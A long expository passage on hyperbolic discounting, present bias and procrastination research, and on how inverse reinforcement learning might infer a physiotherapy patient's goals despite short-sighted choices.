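### Patient people with blurry forecasts

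A person can also look impatient because he can't picture the future clearly. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models someone who is perfectly patient but has to estimate what a future event will be worth to him. He imagines the event, gets a noisy estimate and, knowing it is noisy, moves it towards what such events are usually worth.

If that usual value is zero, the noise has variance n for each unit of delay, and the values of such events have variance V, then his average estimate of an event worth u is

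u · V / (V + nt) = u / (1 + kt), with k = n/V.

This is the same hyperbola, but here k measures how quickly a person's forecasts lose precision with delay, not how much he dislikes waiting. Suppose a healed shoulder is worth 10 to a patient, recovery takes ten weeks, and k is 0.5 per week. On average he estimates the value of recovery at 1.67, so he skips an exercise session with a burden of 2. If a physiotherapist described recovery vividly enough to reduce k to 0.2, his estimate would rise to 3.33 and he would exercise, even though he disliked waiting as much as before.

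Noisy forecasts can also explain a broken resolution. Four weeks before the session, the patient's forecast of the burden is noisy too. With k at 0.5, he estimates the burden at 0.67 and the benefit at 1.25, so he plans to go. On the day, he can judge the burden clearly but his forecast of the benefit is still noisy, so he doesn't go. But he has no reason to commit himself in advance, because his later judgement is better informed.

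The Berkeley experiment by Augenblick and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation. Participants already knew how tedious the tasks were, yet they still put off work when the day came, and most preferred to commit to their earlier choice when doing so was free. They may have misjudged how busy they would be, but it isn't obvious why that would make them put off work on average.

### Hyperbolic choices with no delay

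Enke, Graeber and Oprea's *Complexity and Time* (2024) is the most direct challenge to hyperbolic preferences. They suspected that people find delayed payments hard to value and use rough shortcuts, so their valuations change too little with the length of the delay. They tested this by giving people the same calculation without the delay.

The experiment had 500 participants. In the delay questions, they chose between a hypothetical payment of $40 to $52, up to seven years away, and a series of smaller, earlier sums. In the "mirror" questions, the payment shrank by 4% a set number of times and was then payable immediately. For example, $42 shrunk 12 times is worth $25.73, so anyone who prefers $20 is losing money. The researchers chose 4% because it matched the monthly discounting they estimated from the delay questions. Participants answered both sets in random order, and one in five had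 a chance of being paid for a decision. For the main comparison, the researchers used only the set each person saw first.

| | Delay questions | Mirror questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in apparent annual impatience for each extra year of delay, or 12 extra shrinkings | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Change in apparent annual impatience when both options move 4 or 6 months later, or shrink 4 or 6 more times | −4.2 points | +3.8 points |

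The first row shows how hyperbolic the answers were. People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, which made their answers 86% as hyperbolic as those about real delays. Subadditivity also appeared in the mirror questions. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers, they got the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85, even though the questions involved no delays. This β indicates stronger apparent present bias than the corrected average of 0.94 for money in the largest meta-analysis.

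A similar pattern in both sets of questions doesn't prove that the causes are the same, so the researchers looked for links between people's answers to the two sets. People who gave low values in a mirror question also tended to give low values in the matching delay question. The correlation was 0.34, which is high for research on discounting, but one set of answers still accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in the other.

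In another experiment, 645 people answered delay questions and said how sure they were of each valuation. They also answered some questions twice. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and 60% of the repeated answers differed. Among decisions with no doubt and no inconsistency, the fall in impatience was a tenth as large as among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90% of the fall. That figure is probably too precise, because people who feel sure may differ in other ways. For example, someone who always takes the larger sum without thinking would be confident and consistent.

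The researchers also made the questions harder for 302 people by writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and setting a 25-second limit. Average doubt rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the answers became more hyperbolic. This is better evidence of cause because the researchers changed the difficulty themselves.

In the second row of the table, the interval stays the same length but both options are further away. With real delays, people became slightly more patient, as present bias predicts. In the mirror questions, the effect went the other way, and participants' doubts about their answers didn't predict its size. So complexity explains most of the curve but not this small remaining present bias. The mirror result also counts against similarity as the cause, because shrinking 6 or 12 times should look more alike than shrinking 0 or 6 times, just as months 6 and 12 look more alike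 than today and month 6.

### Whether people understood the mirrors

The mirror method came from research on gambling. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) found that people value "10% of $25 for sure" much as they value a 10% chance of $25. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, a re-analysis of the data by Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, found that 75% of participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and that the other 25% largely valued the riskless versions correctly.

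Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada how careless answers can imitate a psychological bias, and his point also applies to delay. Suppose $42 loses 4% of its value each time it shrinks, and someone picks its value at random from a list running from $2 to $42. Their average answer is about $22. This makes them look extremely impatient if the money has shrunk once, to $40.32, and extraordinarily patient if it has shrunk 84 times, to $1.36. Random answers alone therefore produce a hyperbolic pattern.

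This doesn't show that preferences are hyperbolic, since people can answer questions about real delays carelessly too. But it does make it harder to generalise from a confusing experiment to clearer ones. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the errors of people who passed every comprehension question still lean the same way on average and predict their choices between gambles. Most of these participants valued the riskless payments correctly, but a sizeable minority did not.

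Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran new experiments on gambling with more than 4,000 people for *When Are Decisions Improvable?*. People who mistook a riskless choice for a gamble picked the option that looked safer 71% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest, close to the 50% expected without bias. The researchers also question treating doubt as a sign of error, since people often report low confidence only because they can't know how a gamble will turn out.

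Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, asked 206 people about this objection. In 74% of the answers that gave the unknown outcome as the main reason for doubt, people meant that it made the choice itself harder. Enke and Graeber accept that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether doubt implies a mistake, and suggest that many apparent biases reflect imperfect information instead. They still regard hyperbolic discounting of money as a mistake, because the mirror questions, the doubts, the inconsistent answers and the harder questions all support that view.

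Bernheim and colleagues didn't test mirrors of delay, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication of those yet. Participants may be less likely to confuse delay mirrors with real delays than to confuse Oprea's riskless payments with his gambles. Those who saw the delay mirrors first didn't know that questions about delay would follow, whereas the riskless payments used the same sets of boxes as the gambles. A replication that checked whether people understood each question would help settle the matter.

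### What survives for work

These rival explanations mainly cast doubt on estimates that come from the shape of the discount curve for money, such as k from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire or β from a model fitted to many different delays. They cast much less doubt on experiments in which people make choices about the same two dates in advance and again when the first date arrives.

Insensitivity to the length of the delay can't easily explain why the Berkeley participants cut back their work for the sooner week once it arrived, because the two weeks were the same distance apart both times they chose. Random mistakes would make the answers noisier, but they wouldn't obviously reduce the work people chose for today. Still, Enke and colleagues suggest that complexity may also distort choices about consumption, and say that testing this will take new experiments. A mirror for unpleasant work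 would be hard to design, because people feel the burden rather than calculate it.

The shoulder patient's app therefore shouldn't take his k from a money questionnaire and assume it describes his attitude to exercise, because part of that number may reflect how well he does mental arithmetic.

### Choosing between information and earlier rewards

If a patient undervalues recovery because he finds it hard to judge, clearer information should help. The app could tell him how much movement people with similar injuries usually regain by week ten, and how much of that they lose if they skip half their sessions. Some evidence suggests that uncertain people welcome guidance. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* found that participants who worried about choosing wrongly were twice as likely as others to follow an expert's advice to be more patient.

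Clearer information won't always make people more patient. In the delay experiments, unsure people were less patient than sure ones over short delays but more patient over long ones. Helping people with the calculation could therefore make them more willing to wait ten weeks for a benefit but less willing to wait seven years.

If the problem is present bias, the patient may already know what recovery is worth and still skip today's session. He then needs a reward that arrives sooner or a way to commit in advance. Explaining the benefits again would probably annoy him without helping.

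The app can look for clues in whether he plans too few sessions or skips ones he planned. If he plans only one session for the week when his physiotherapist recommends five, he may be undervaluing recovery, but he may also dislike the exercises or care little about the shoulder. The app could explain the benefits and see whether he plans more. If he plans five sessions on Sunday but skips two of them when the days come, he probably doesn't need better information about recovery.

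## What procrastination reveals about discounting and effort

Outside experiments, students, taxpayers and patients put off unpleasant tasks. If steep discounting and effort costs explain why people fall short of their goals, people who discount more steeply should put things off for longer.

*The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) defines procrastination as voluntarily putting off something one intended to do, while expecting to be worse off for the delay. Suppose three students have written nothing a week before an essay is due. One always planned to write it in the last week, after his exams. Another meant to start three weeks ago and regrets the delay. The third has decided not to hand it in. Only the second is procrastinating, but a log of words written would be blank for all three.

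O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person, who puts off his report every Saturday, doesn't quite fit Steel's definition, because each time he believes that waiting one more week is best. According to *Procrastination and Impatience*, some economists reserve "procrastination" for unplanned delay caused by wrong beliefs, like his, and use "delay" for postponement by people who correctly foresee what they will do. An assistant can cover both definitions of procrastination by recording when a person plans to start and asking later whether he regrets the delay.

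Many people regret procrastinating. Steel cites estimates that almost half of college students procrastinate consistently and problematically, and that over 95% of procrastinators want to do it less. The habit also seems to last. When 281 people answered the same procrastination questionnaire ten years apart, their two scores correlated at 0.77.

### Temporal motivation theory

The best-known formula for procrastination comes from Steel and König (2006), in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, who call their approach temporal motivation theory. Its core is

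utility = (expectancy × value) / (Z + Γ · D),

where expectancy is the chance that the work will bring the reward, value is how much the person wants the reward, D is the delay until it arrives, and Γ is the person's sensitivity to delay. Z is a constant that stops the utility from becoming infinite when there is no delay. If Z = 1, this is the expected reward multiplied by a hyperbolic discount function with k = Γ. Steel and König extend the formula with ideas from research on risky choices and on human needs.

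Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good grade is worth 100 to a student and an evening with friends is worth 10 to him straight away. He starts his essay when the utility of working rises above 10.

| Student | Expectancy | Γ per day | Starts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and fairly patient | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14 days before the deadline |
| Doubts his ability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6 days before |
| More short-sighted | 0.8 | 1 | 7 days before |

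Doubt and short-sightedness delay these students by about the same amount, but encouragement might help only the one who doubts. The formula has no separate term for effort, so it gives a student who hates writing a lower value and can't distinguish him from one who cares little about the grade.

Steel's meta-analysis of 691 correlations broadly supports a role for both discounting and effort in procrastination. Task aversiveness, delay, low confidence in one's abilities and impulsiveness strongly and consistently predicted procrastination, while neuroticism and sensation seeking were only weakly related to it. Steel points out that aversiveness alone mainly explains why people avoid a task, not why they do it later. If writing is as unpleasant next week as today, a person needs another reason to prefer next week, and discounting provides one.

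These correlations show that each part of the formula is related to procrastination, but not that people combine the parts as the formula says. Low conscientiousness was another strong predictor, but one questionnaire measures it with items that practically describe procrastination, such as "Before working, I waste time". *Only a matter of time* (2024) tested the theory on behaviour instead, using the e-learning records of 127 psychology students preparing for a statistics exam. A score that combined expectancy, value, sensitivity to delay and time until the exam predicted when they studied. This may be partly because the score rises as the exam approaches, when students tend to study more anyway.

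### Measured discounting and real delay

A more direct test measures discounting in one task and procrastination in another. In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) tested psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester. The students could choose when to take part, there were plenty of openings, and finishing early earned them nothing. Two weeks after the semester ended, the researchers estimated each student's hyperbolic discount rate k from choices about money, one of which could actually be paid out.

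Zhang and Ma averaged the days on which a student completed each half-hour of participation, because two students can finish on the same day even if one works steadily and the other rushes at the end. Among the 84 students in the analysis, this average ranged from day 19 to day 101, and its correlation with the logarithm of k was 0.28. After adjustment for age and gender, the average was 3.6 days later for a student whose k was about 2.7 times as high. The gap between the most and least patient students would be about 23 days.

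The correlation with the day students finished was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Zhang and Ma suggest that the full record of work gives a more precise measure, but 0.21 and 0.28 are too close for this sample to show a real difference. They left out students who kept working after seven hours, possibly for extra credit, so the result may not hold for more ambitious students.

Zhang and Ma describe three earlier tests of whether people who discount the future more also procrastinate more. Only *Procrastination and Impatience* found a positive correlation, in two tasks that rewarded people for finishing early but not in a third task without such rewards.

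### Effort that shrinks with distance

Perhaps these tests measured the wrong kind of discounting. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022) estimated separate discount rates for reward and effort. They first asked people to put prices on both, for example by saying how many sit-ups they would do for €5. People then chose between smaller, sooner amounts and larger, later ones. Among the 43 people in the main experiment, the average discount rate was higher for effort than for reward.

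In their model, the value of doing a task after d days is

V(d) = R / (1 + k_R · d) − E / (1 + k_E · d),

where R is the reward, E is the effort cost, and k_R and k_E are their discount rates. Suppose filling in a form has an effort cost of 8 and brings a reward of 10 as soon as it's done. With k_R = 0.05 and k_E = 0.3 per day, doing it today is worth 2 and doing it tomorrow is worth 3.4. The best day looks like day 6, at 4.8. When day 6 comes, the effort cost is back to 8 and the best day is day 12. If both rates were the same, the form would be worth most today.

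A model of people that uses one discount function for everything can explain why they put off exercises whose benefits come ten weeks later, but not why they put off a worthwhile task with an immediate reward, such as redeeming a gift voucher. *Modeling procrastination* (2020) proposes that a task seems less unpleasant when people schedule it for later.

Le Bouc and Pessiglione tested the idea in the laboratory and at home. In the laboratory, people repeatedly chose between doing a task for a reward now or tomorrow. At home, they had 30 days to fill in ten administrative forms, and believed they would be paid for the study only if they returned the forms on time. People who discounted effort more steeply procrastinated more in both tests. Reward discounting made no significant difference, but a study of 37 people would miss a correlation as small as Zhang and Ma's more than half the time.

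| What was used to predict delay | Measure of delay | People | Result | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward discounting | Average day of research participation | 84 | r = 0.28 | 92% |
| Reward discounting | Day of finishing | 84 | r = 0.21 | 96% |
| Three discount rates, age and gender | Choosing "tomorrow" | 43 | R² = 0.24 | 76% |
| Three discount rates, age and gender | Days to return the forms | 37 | R² = 0.22 | 78% |
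| Model of daily decisions | Days to return the forms | 37 | r = 0.29 | 92% |

The third discount rate was for punishments, such as mild electric shocks. The two results with five predictors look better than they are, because in samples this small, five unrelated predictors would explain about 12 to 14% of the variance by chance. The model in the last row uses the discount rates from the earlier choices to simulate a person who decides afresh each day whether to do the forms. It did better than one in which people picked a date at the start and kept to it, but it left most of the differences between people unexplained.

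The effort discounting rate that Le Bouc and Pessiglione measured could also partly reflect the value of flexibility. In their main experiment, a delay of ten days meant that people could do the work at any time within ten days. In a pilot with eight people, the work had a fixed date, and they showed no preference for later effort. Le Bouc and Pessiglione suggest that a fixed date makes people dread the task, but people may also like longer time limits because they can choose a convenient day.

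### Different reasons for the same delay

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, used the records of 173 students from Zhang and Ma's study, including those who did extra hours. They sorted them into eight patterns, from early finishers to students who did almost everything at the end. They simulated the semester as a Markov decision process with 16 weekly steps, in which the state is the amount of work done and the action is how much to attempt.

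One of three simulated explanations for delay is that credit arrives only at the end of the semester and the student discounts it exponentially. With a weekly discount factor of γ = 1, meaning no discounting, he works early, but with γ = 0.9 he leaves the work until late. If the credit arrives as soon as he finishes, this delay disappears unless effort costs are strongly convex.

In the second simulation, the student discounts effort more steeply than reward, with weekly factors of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for reward. At the start he plans to begin in week 2, but in week 2 he plans to begin in week 4, and he keeps postponing until the end. In the third simulation, the student can wait for an interesting experiment, which has a 5% chance of appearing each week. A patient student waits for it, while one with γ = 0.9 takes whatever is available now. An app that interpreted delay as a sign of a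 low γ would therefore mistake the patient student for an impatient one.

Together, the simulations reproduced most of the patterns. But Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulations with the records by eye, so they can't say how many students delayed for each reason or how much of the variation each reason explains. *Now or later* fitted a model to the same semester task and found that discounting, effort and the chance of completing the work all helped explain the students' delays. The discount factors inferred from the students' work also correlated with those inferred from their choices about money, which suggests that the inferred factors partly reflect their patience.

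People may also put work off for reasons that none of these models include. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting models do not easily explain which tasks people put off, why putting them off often feels bad, and when people finally start. It proposes a model in which people judge their own competence by their progress. A student who fears that a slow start would show he is bad at writing might avoid starting, and a larger or earlier reward might not remove that fear.

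### Tax returns and deadlines

Tax filing offers evidence from larger groups and higher stakes. Steel cites a survey by the tax firm H&R Block which found that procrastinating on taxes costs people $400 on average, because they rush and make mistakes. In *Procrastination in the Field*, Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2023) studied about 22,000 low-income taxpayers in the United States. They found that more people filed close to the deadline than they estimated would under exponential discounting, and that present bias fitted the timing better.

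The researchers couldn't observe the hassle of filing, so this result depends on assumptions about it. In their main method, they take δ as known and assume that the hassle varies from day to day according to a particular statistical distribution.

Deadline experiments test whether people know they procrastinate and can do something about it. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Ariely and Wertenbroch let one section of a course choose binding deadlines for three papers. Most students chose dates before the last day, even though setting all three deadlines on that day would have given them the most freedom. Another section had evenly spaced deadlines and got better grades. In a second experiment, 60 people proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those with a single final deadline found the fewest, and those who set their own came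 in between. So people seem to foresee some of their procrastination, but don't set the deadlines that would help them most.

Later experiments did not reproduce the benefit of deadlines. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks, and weekly targets did not help them finish. Bisin and Hyndman found that students wanted to set their own deadlines, but that the deadlines did little to help them complete more tasks.

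The tasks differed, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other. An early deadline stops people from putting work off for no good reason, but it also stops them from waiting for a quieter week. It should help only if the first effect is larger. The same trade-off applies to an app that splits a patient's exercise plan into weekly targets.

### Procrastination with a constant discount rate

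Fischer (2001), in *Read This Paper Later*, showed that a person with a constant discount rate can also leave most of a task until the end, so late work doesn't require time inconsistency. Because this person planned the delay from the start, he may not meet Steel's definition of procrastination, but his record of work can look the same as a procrastinator's. But this explanation requires an extremely high discount rate.

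The formula for spreading work under convex effort costs gives a rough idea of how high the discount rate would have to be. If a student's effort cost is his hours squared and his weekly discount factor is γ, he multiplies his hours by 1/γ each week. With a γ of 0.91, he does 10% more each week, and so about four times as much in the last week of a 16-week semester as in the first. But at that rate, a reward a year away keeps only 0.7% of its value. To do half of all the work in the last week, he needs a γ of 0.5, and then a reward three months away keeps only about 0.01%. Someone who discounted future rewards this steeply would seem to have little reason to go to university.

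The required rate is lower if effort costs are closer to linear. With a power of 1.1 instead of 2, a γ of 0.93 is enough for a student to do half the work in the last week, though a reward a year away still keeps less than 3% of its value. Chebolu and Dayan's simulated student has linear costs, but he also discounts very steeply over a year, with a γ of 0.9 per week. *A normative account of procrastination and its correlates, consequences, and interventions* likewise identifies the shape of effort costs as an underexplored cause of delay. In its model, a rational person may start slowly and speed up, work at the last minute, or never work.

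### Why completion times can't identify present bias

Under Fischer's argument, a researcher could still try to estimate β from delay by rejecting constant discounting whenever it requires an absurd rate. Heidhues and Strack (2021) show in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that this approach fails for one-off tasks such as paying a fine or filing a tax return. In their model, even a person who doesn't discount at all can leave a task until the last minute.

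They suppose that the burden of the task changes from day to day. Filing a tax return is easy on a free evening and awful after a long day at work. Each day the person sees today's burden but not tomorrow's, and every day's burden comes from the same probability distribution. He does the task if today is better than what he expects from waiting. For a sophisticated person, the value of waiting on day t is

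vₜ = βδ · E[y if y > vₜ₊₁, otherwise 0] + δ · P(y ≤ vₜ₊₁) · vₜ₊₁,

where y is tomorrow's payoff from doing the task, which is negative if the task is a burden. The first term covers the chance that tomorrow is good enough to do it. The second covers the chance that he waits again, and needs no extra β because vₜ₊₁ already includes it.

As a deadline approaches, a person has fewer chances left of getting a day when the task is easy, so he becomes willing to do it on harder days. If he hasn't done it yet, he is at least as likely to do it each day as he was the day before. Heidhues and Strack prove that this holds for any degree of present bias (β) and any long-run discount factor (δ), however well he foresees his own behaviour. So a rush before the deadline is not evidence of present bias.

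They also prove the reverse. If a person is either sophisticated or completely naive, then for any β and any pattern of completion in which this probability never falls, some distribution of burdens will make them produce exactly that pattern.

A researcher who sees only when people finish a task can't always tell whether they have present bias. Suppose δ = 1, everyone has to finish within two days, and half of the people finish on the first. They might have no present bias and face a burden of 1 or 3 each day with equal probability. The expected burden of waiting is then 2, so they do the task on the first day only if that day's burden is 1. Or they might have a β of 0.4 and face a burden of 1 or 9 with equal probability. Tomorrow's expected burden is 5, but they weigh it at 2, so they too do the task on the first day only if the burden is 1.

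Researchers usually estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias who had five days to finish a task, with payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. They then estimated β as a researcher might, using the exact completion probabilities, the correct δ, and the correct mean and variance of the payoffs, so that only the assumed shape was wrong.

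| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated β, if the person is naive |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 |

Most of these estimates would look plausible beside those from laboratory experiments. The normal distribution fitted the completion probabilities so closely that the researcher would have seen no sign of a mistake. More data doesn't necessarily help. In a version where the person's true β was 0.9, some estimates moved further from the truth as the number of days grew.

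This doesn't show that present bias is rare or that the tax-filing estimates are wrong. Martinez and colleagues responded to an early version of the argument by checking their results under other distributions, but their estimate of β can be no more reliable than their assumptions about the hassle of filing.

### Data that would settle it

A researcher needs to know what waiting is worth to a person to tell present bias from waiting for an easier day. Heidhues and Strack suggest asking the person at several points how much they would pay to have someone else file their taxes immediately, with no hassle. The value of waiting should fall quickly as the deadline nears if the person is waiting for an easy day, and more slowly if they just want to avoid work now.

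Even this takes a lot of data. In the five-day example, any β from 0.82 to 1.28 fits the answers, even if the researcher knows that δ is 1. With 20 days, the researcher can estimate β precisely if they know δ, but otherwise they still can't rule out a β of 0.84.

The deadlines people choose may also be informative. In Heidhues and Strack's model, nobody wants an earlier deadline, not even a sophisticated person with strong present bias, because it leaves fewer days on which the task might be easy. Ariely and Wertenbroch's students did choose earlier deadlines, so the model leaves out something that mattered to them. They may have expected later weeks to be busier, or thought that early deadlines sounded sensible.

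For repeated tasks like physiotherapy, comparing a patient's plans with his later choices can reveal present bias only if he can depart from the plan in both directions. If he plans to exercise every day, he can only depart from the plan by skipping, so he may look present-biased even if he skips only when his shoulder is unusually sore. If he plans a number of repetitions instead, he can do more on a good day and fewer on a bad one. Unexpectedly good and bad days should roughly cancel out over many weeks, so if he still does fewer repetitions than he planned on average, present bias becomes a more likely explanation.

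## Inferring a person's goals from short-sighted behaviour

Heidhues and Strack's result means an app can't detect present bias just from when a patient acts. The problem gets harder if the app also has to infer how much he wants his shoulder to heal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring goals, can give very different answers under different assumptions about how he makes decisions.

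### From behaviour to rewards

Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Economists had already developed a very similar method, called dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In both methods, a program tries a set of rewards, solves the Markov decision process to see what someone with those rewards would do, and compares this with what the person did. It then changes the rewards to improve the match.

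Economists and machine-learning researchers often use the same noisy-choice formula but interpret it differently. Economists assume that a person always takes his best option, and that his choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects them, such as a sick child at home. Machine-learning researchers treat the randomness as part of how he chooses.

Knowing a person's rewards helps to predict their behaviour in new circumstances, which a record of their habits may not do. Researchers at Google inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, in the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. Discounting probably matters little for drivers, because they get the benefit of a good route within hours, but it matters much more for the shoulder patient.

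Suppose an app thinks a patient is equally likely to value a healed shoulder at 2 or at 10. One session has a burden of 2 and would heal the shoulder ten weeks later, and the patient's noise parameter α is 1. He skips three times. The app calculates how likely three skips would be under each value, then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule.

| γ per week that the app assumes | Probability that he values recovery at 10, after three skips |
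|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 in 3 billion |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

The three skips are the same in every row. If the app assumes no discounting, it infers that he almost certainly cares little about his shoulder. If it assumes a γ of 0.5, the skips leave its estimate essentially unchanged, because a benefit ten weeks away would then have almost no effect on his choice.

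### The donut shop and the café

The app could instead treat the discount rate as another unknown. Evans and colleagues infer a person's utilities, beliefs and hyperbolic discount rate k together. Their simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a person can enjoy a donut and regret it soon afterwards.

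As an invented example, suppose k is 1 per step. A donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and the café is worth 6 at both times. Without discounting, the donut is worth 2 in total and the café is worth 12.

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop, 2 steps away | 1.33 | |
| Second donut shop, 3 steps away | 0.90 | 6.00 |
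| Café by the short route, 5 steps | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Café by the long route, 7 steps | 1.42 | |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route and gives in when she passes the second donut shop. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that she would give in there too, so she takes the long route and reaches the café.

The program has to infer people's goals from these walks. Someone with steady preferences who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop, so Alice must be either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, then with the numbers above, the café's utility to her at each of the two times must be between 4.3 and 10.3. With a lower utility she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and with a higher one she would have resisted the farther shop.

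Beth's detour is more ambiguous. She may like the café moderately and discount moderately, or like it more and discount more steeply. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there because she didn't know it was closed. The program accounts for all these explanations by calculating how likely the walk is under every combination of utilities, beliefs, k, noise and type of person (consistent, naive or sophisticated).

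In Evans and colleagues' best-known example, the same person makes three trips, choosing the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her café trip looks like a deliberate detour to avoid temptation. The probability is higher if the model gives less prior weight to very noisy behaviour. Since 0.59 is not far above one half, the program should keep asking questions rather than steer her to the café.

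Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. They showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's walk, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and these people rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who did not see the earlier trips, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched this second group's.

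For the three trips, 54% of 50 judges thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Even a clear majority would show only that the model's inferences match people's, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to check.

### When short-sightedness is informative

Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating people whose rewards they had set themselves. In one set of tests, they generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 equally likely sets of rewards. A program calculated the probability of each set from up to 30 steps of behaviour. The simulated people's failings included a low γ, a short planning horizon and hyperbolic values.

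If the program had an exact model of how a person chose, it could infer more about the goals of a flawed person than those of a perfectly rational one. With 30 steps of behaviour to observe, this was true for at least one level of severity of every flaw except a distorted view of gains and losses.

The shoulder patient's choices can reveal more about his goals if he discounts the future. Suppose a session has a burden of 2. If he doesn't discount at all, he exercises whether recovery is worth 3 or 10 to him, so an app can't tell which it is from his behaviour. If his weekly discount factor γ is 0.9, he exercises only when recovery is worth more than 5.7. If he also chooses without noise, an app that knows his γ can rule out a value of 3 once it sees him exercise.

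Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving. A driver wanted to move into a lane between two slower cars, and the program had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between the cars, but those who planned three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of estimated and true rewards (1 is a perfect match) |
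|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the reported log loss, and random guessing would give 25%. The last column comes from a different inference method, tested with one weight on speed. A poor reward estimate harmed the car's driving less than its similarity score suggests. A car using the worst estimate still achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight ahead.

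The results were much worse when the program modelled a biased person as noisily rational. It often gave the true rewards a lower probability after seeing the person's behaviour than before. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond his planning horizon. The program infers that the small reward is worth almost as much as the large one.

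In many cases, the program did better than the noise model even when it assumed the right failing but the wrong severity. It also did better when it treated a short planning horizon as a low γ, or the reverse. This is encouraging for anyone who has to choose between these models with little data. But because of the formula Chan and colleagues used, the simulated hyperbolic people never reversed a preference, so the tests provide little evidence about people who break their plans.

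### What unlimited data can't reveal

In these tests the program had a short list of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if the rewards could be anything, the program couldn't learn enough to find the best plan under a discount function different from the person's, even if it knew his discount function and noise level and could watch him forever.

This is because choices reveal only differences in value between the available actions. The table shows two invented patients who both discount hyperbolically with k = 1 per week. For both, a session has a burden of 2 and heals the shoulder in ten weeks. One wants to recover, while the other cares little about recovery but feels guilty when he skips a session.

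| | Wants to recover | Feels guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a healed shoulder | 10 | 1.2 |
| Value of skipping | 0 | −0.8 |
| Advantage of exercising, as he sees it today | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| The same, if a helper uses γ = 0.95 per week | +3.99 | −0.48 |
| The same, as he saw it four weeks ago | +0.27 | −0.16 |

Both patients see the same disadvantage in exercising today, so they skip equally often at any given noise level. Observing more of these choices therefore won't tell them apart. But an app that plans more patiently than they do should encourage only the one who wants to recover.

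The proof covers any two different discount functions, including two exponential ones, so this problem can arise without hyperbolic discounting. For example, the proof applies to an assistant that predicts a patient's choices with a γ of 0.8 and plans on his behalf with a γ of 0.95.

Skalse and Abate prove two versions of the result. In the first, the ambiguity arises in at least one environment if the two discount functions differ at any point within the longest possible task. The second covers almost every environment, but assumes that the two functions give different weights to the next step. Both versions apply to resolute, naive and sophisticated people who choose with some noise, in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps.

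The app can still tell these patients apart when one of the conditions doesn't hold. The proofs allow any reward for any event, so the ambiguity in the table disappears if the app knows that skipping doesn't make the patient feel bad. The app could also watch him in a different situation. If a treatment with the same burden worked in two weeks, the patient who wants to recover would usually accept it and the guilty one would usually refuse.

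Asking the patients for a plan would help too. Four weeks ahead, the one who wants to recover intends to exercise and the other doesn't, as the last row shows. A sincere plan can therefore reveal something about a patient's goals that his behaviour on the day can't.

### Separating goals from biases

Skalse and Abate's program starts with the correct model of how the person discounts future rewards. A real assistant has to learn this as well, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both goals and biases (summarised in Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Some absurd explanations always fit the data, and choosing the simplest overall explanation doesn't rule them out.

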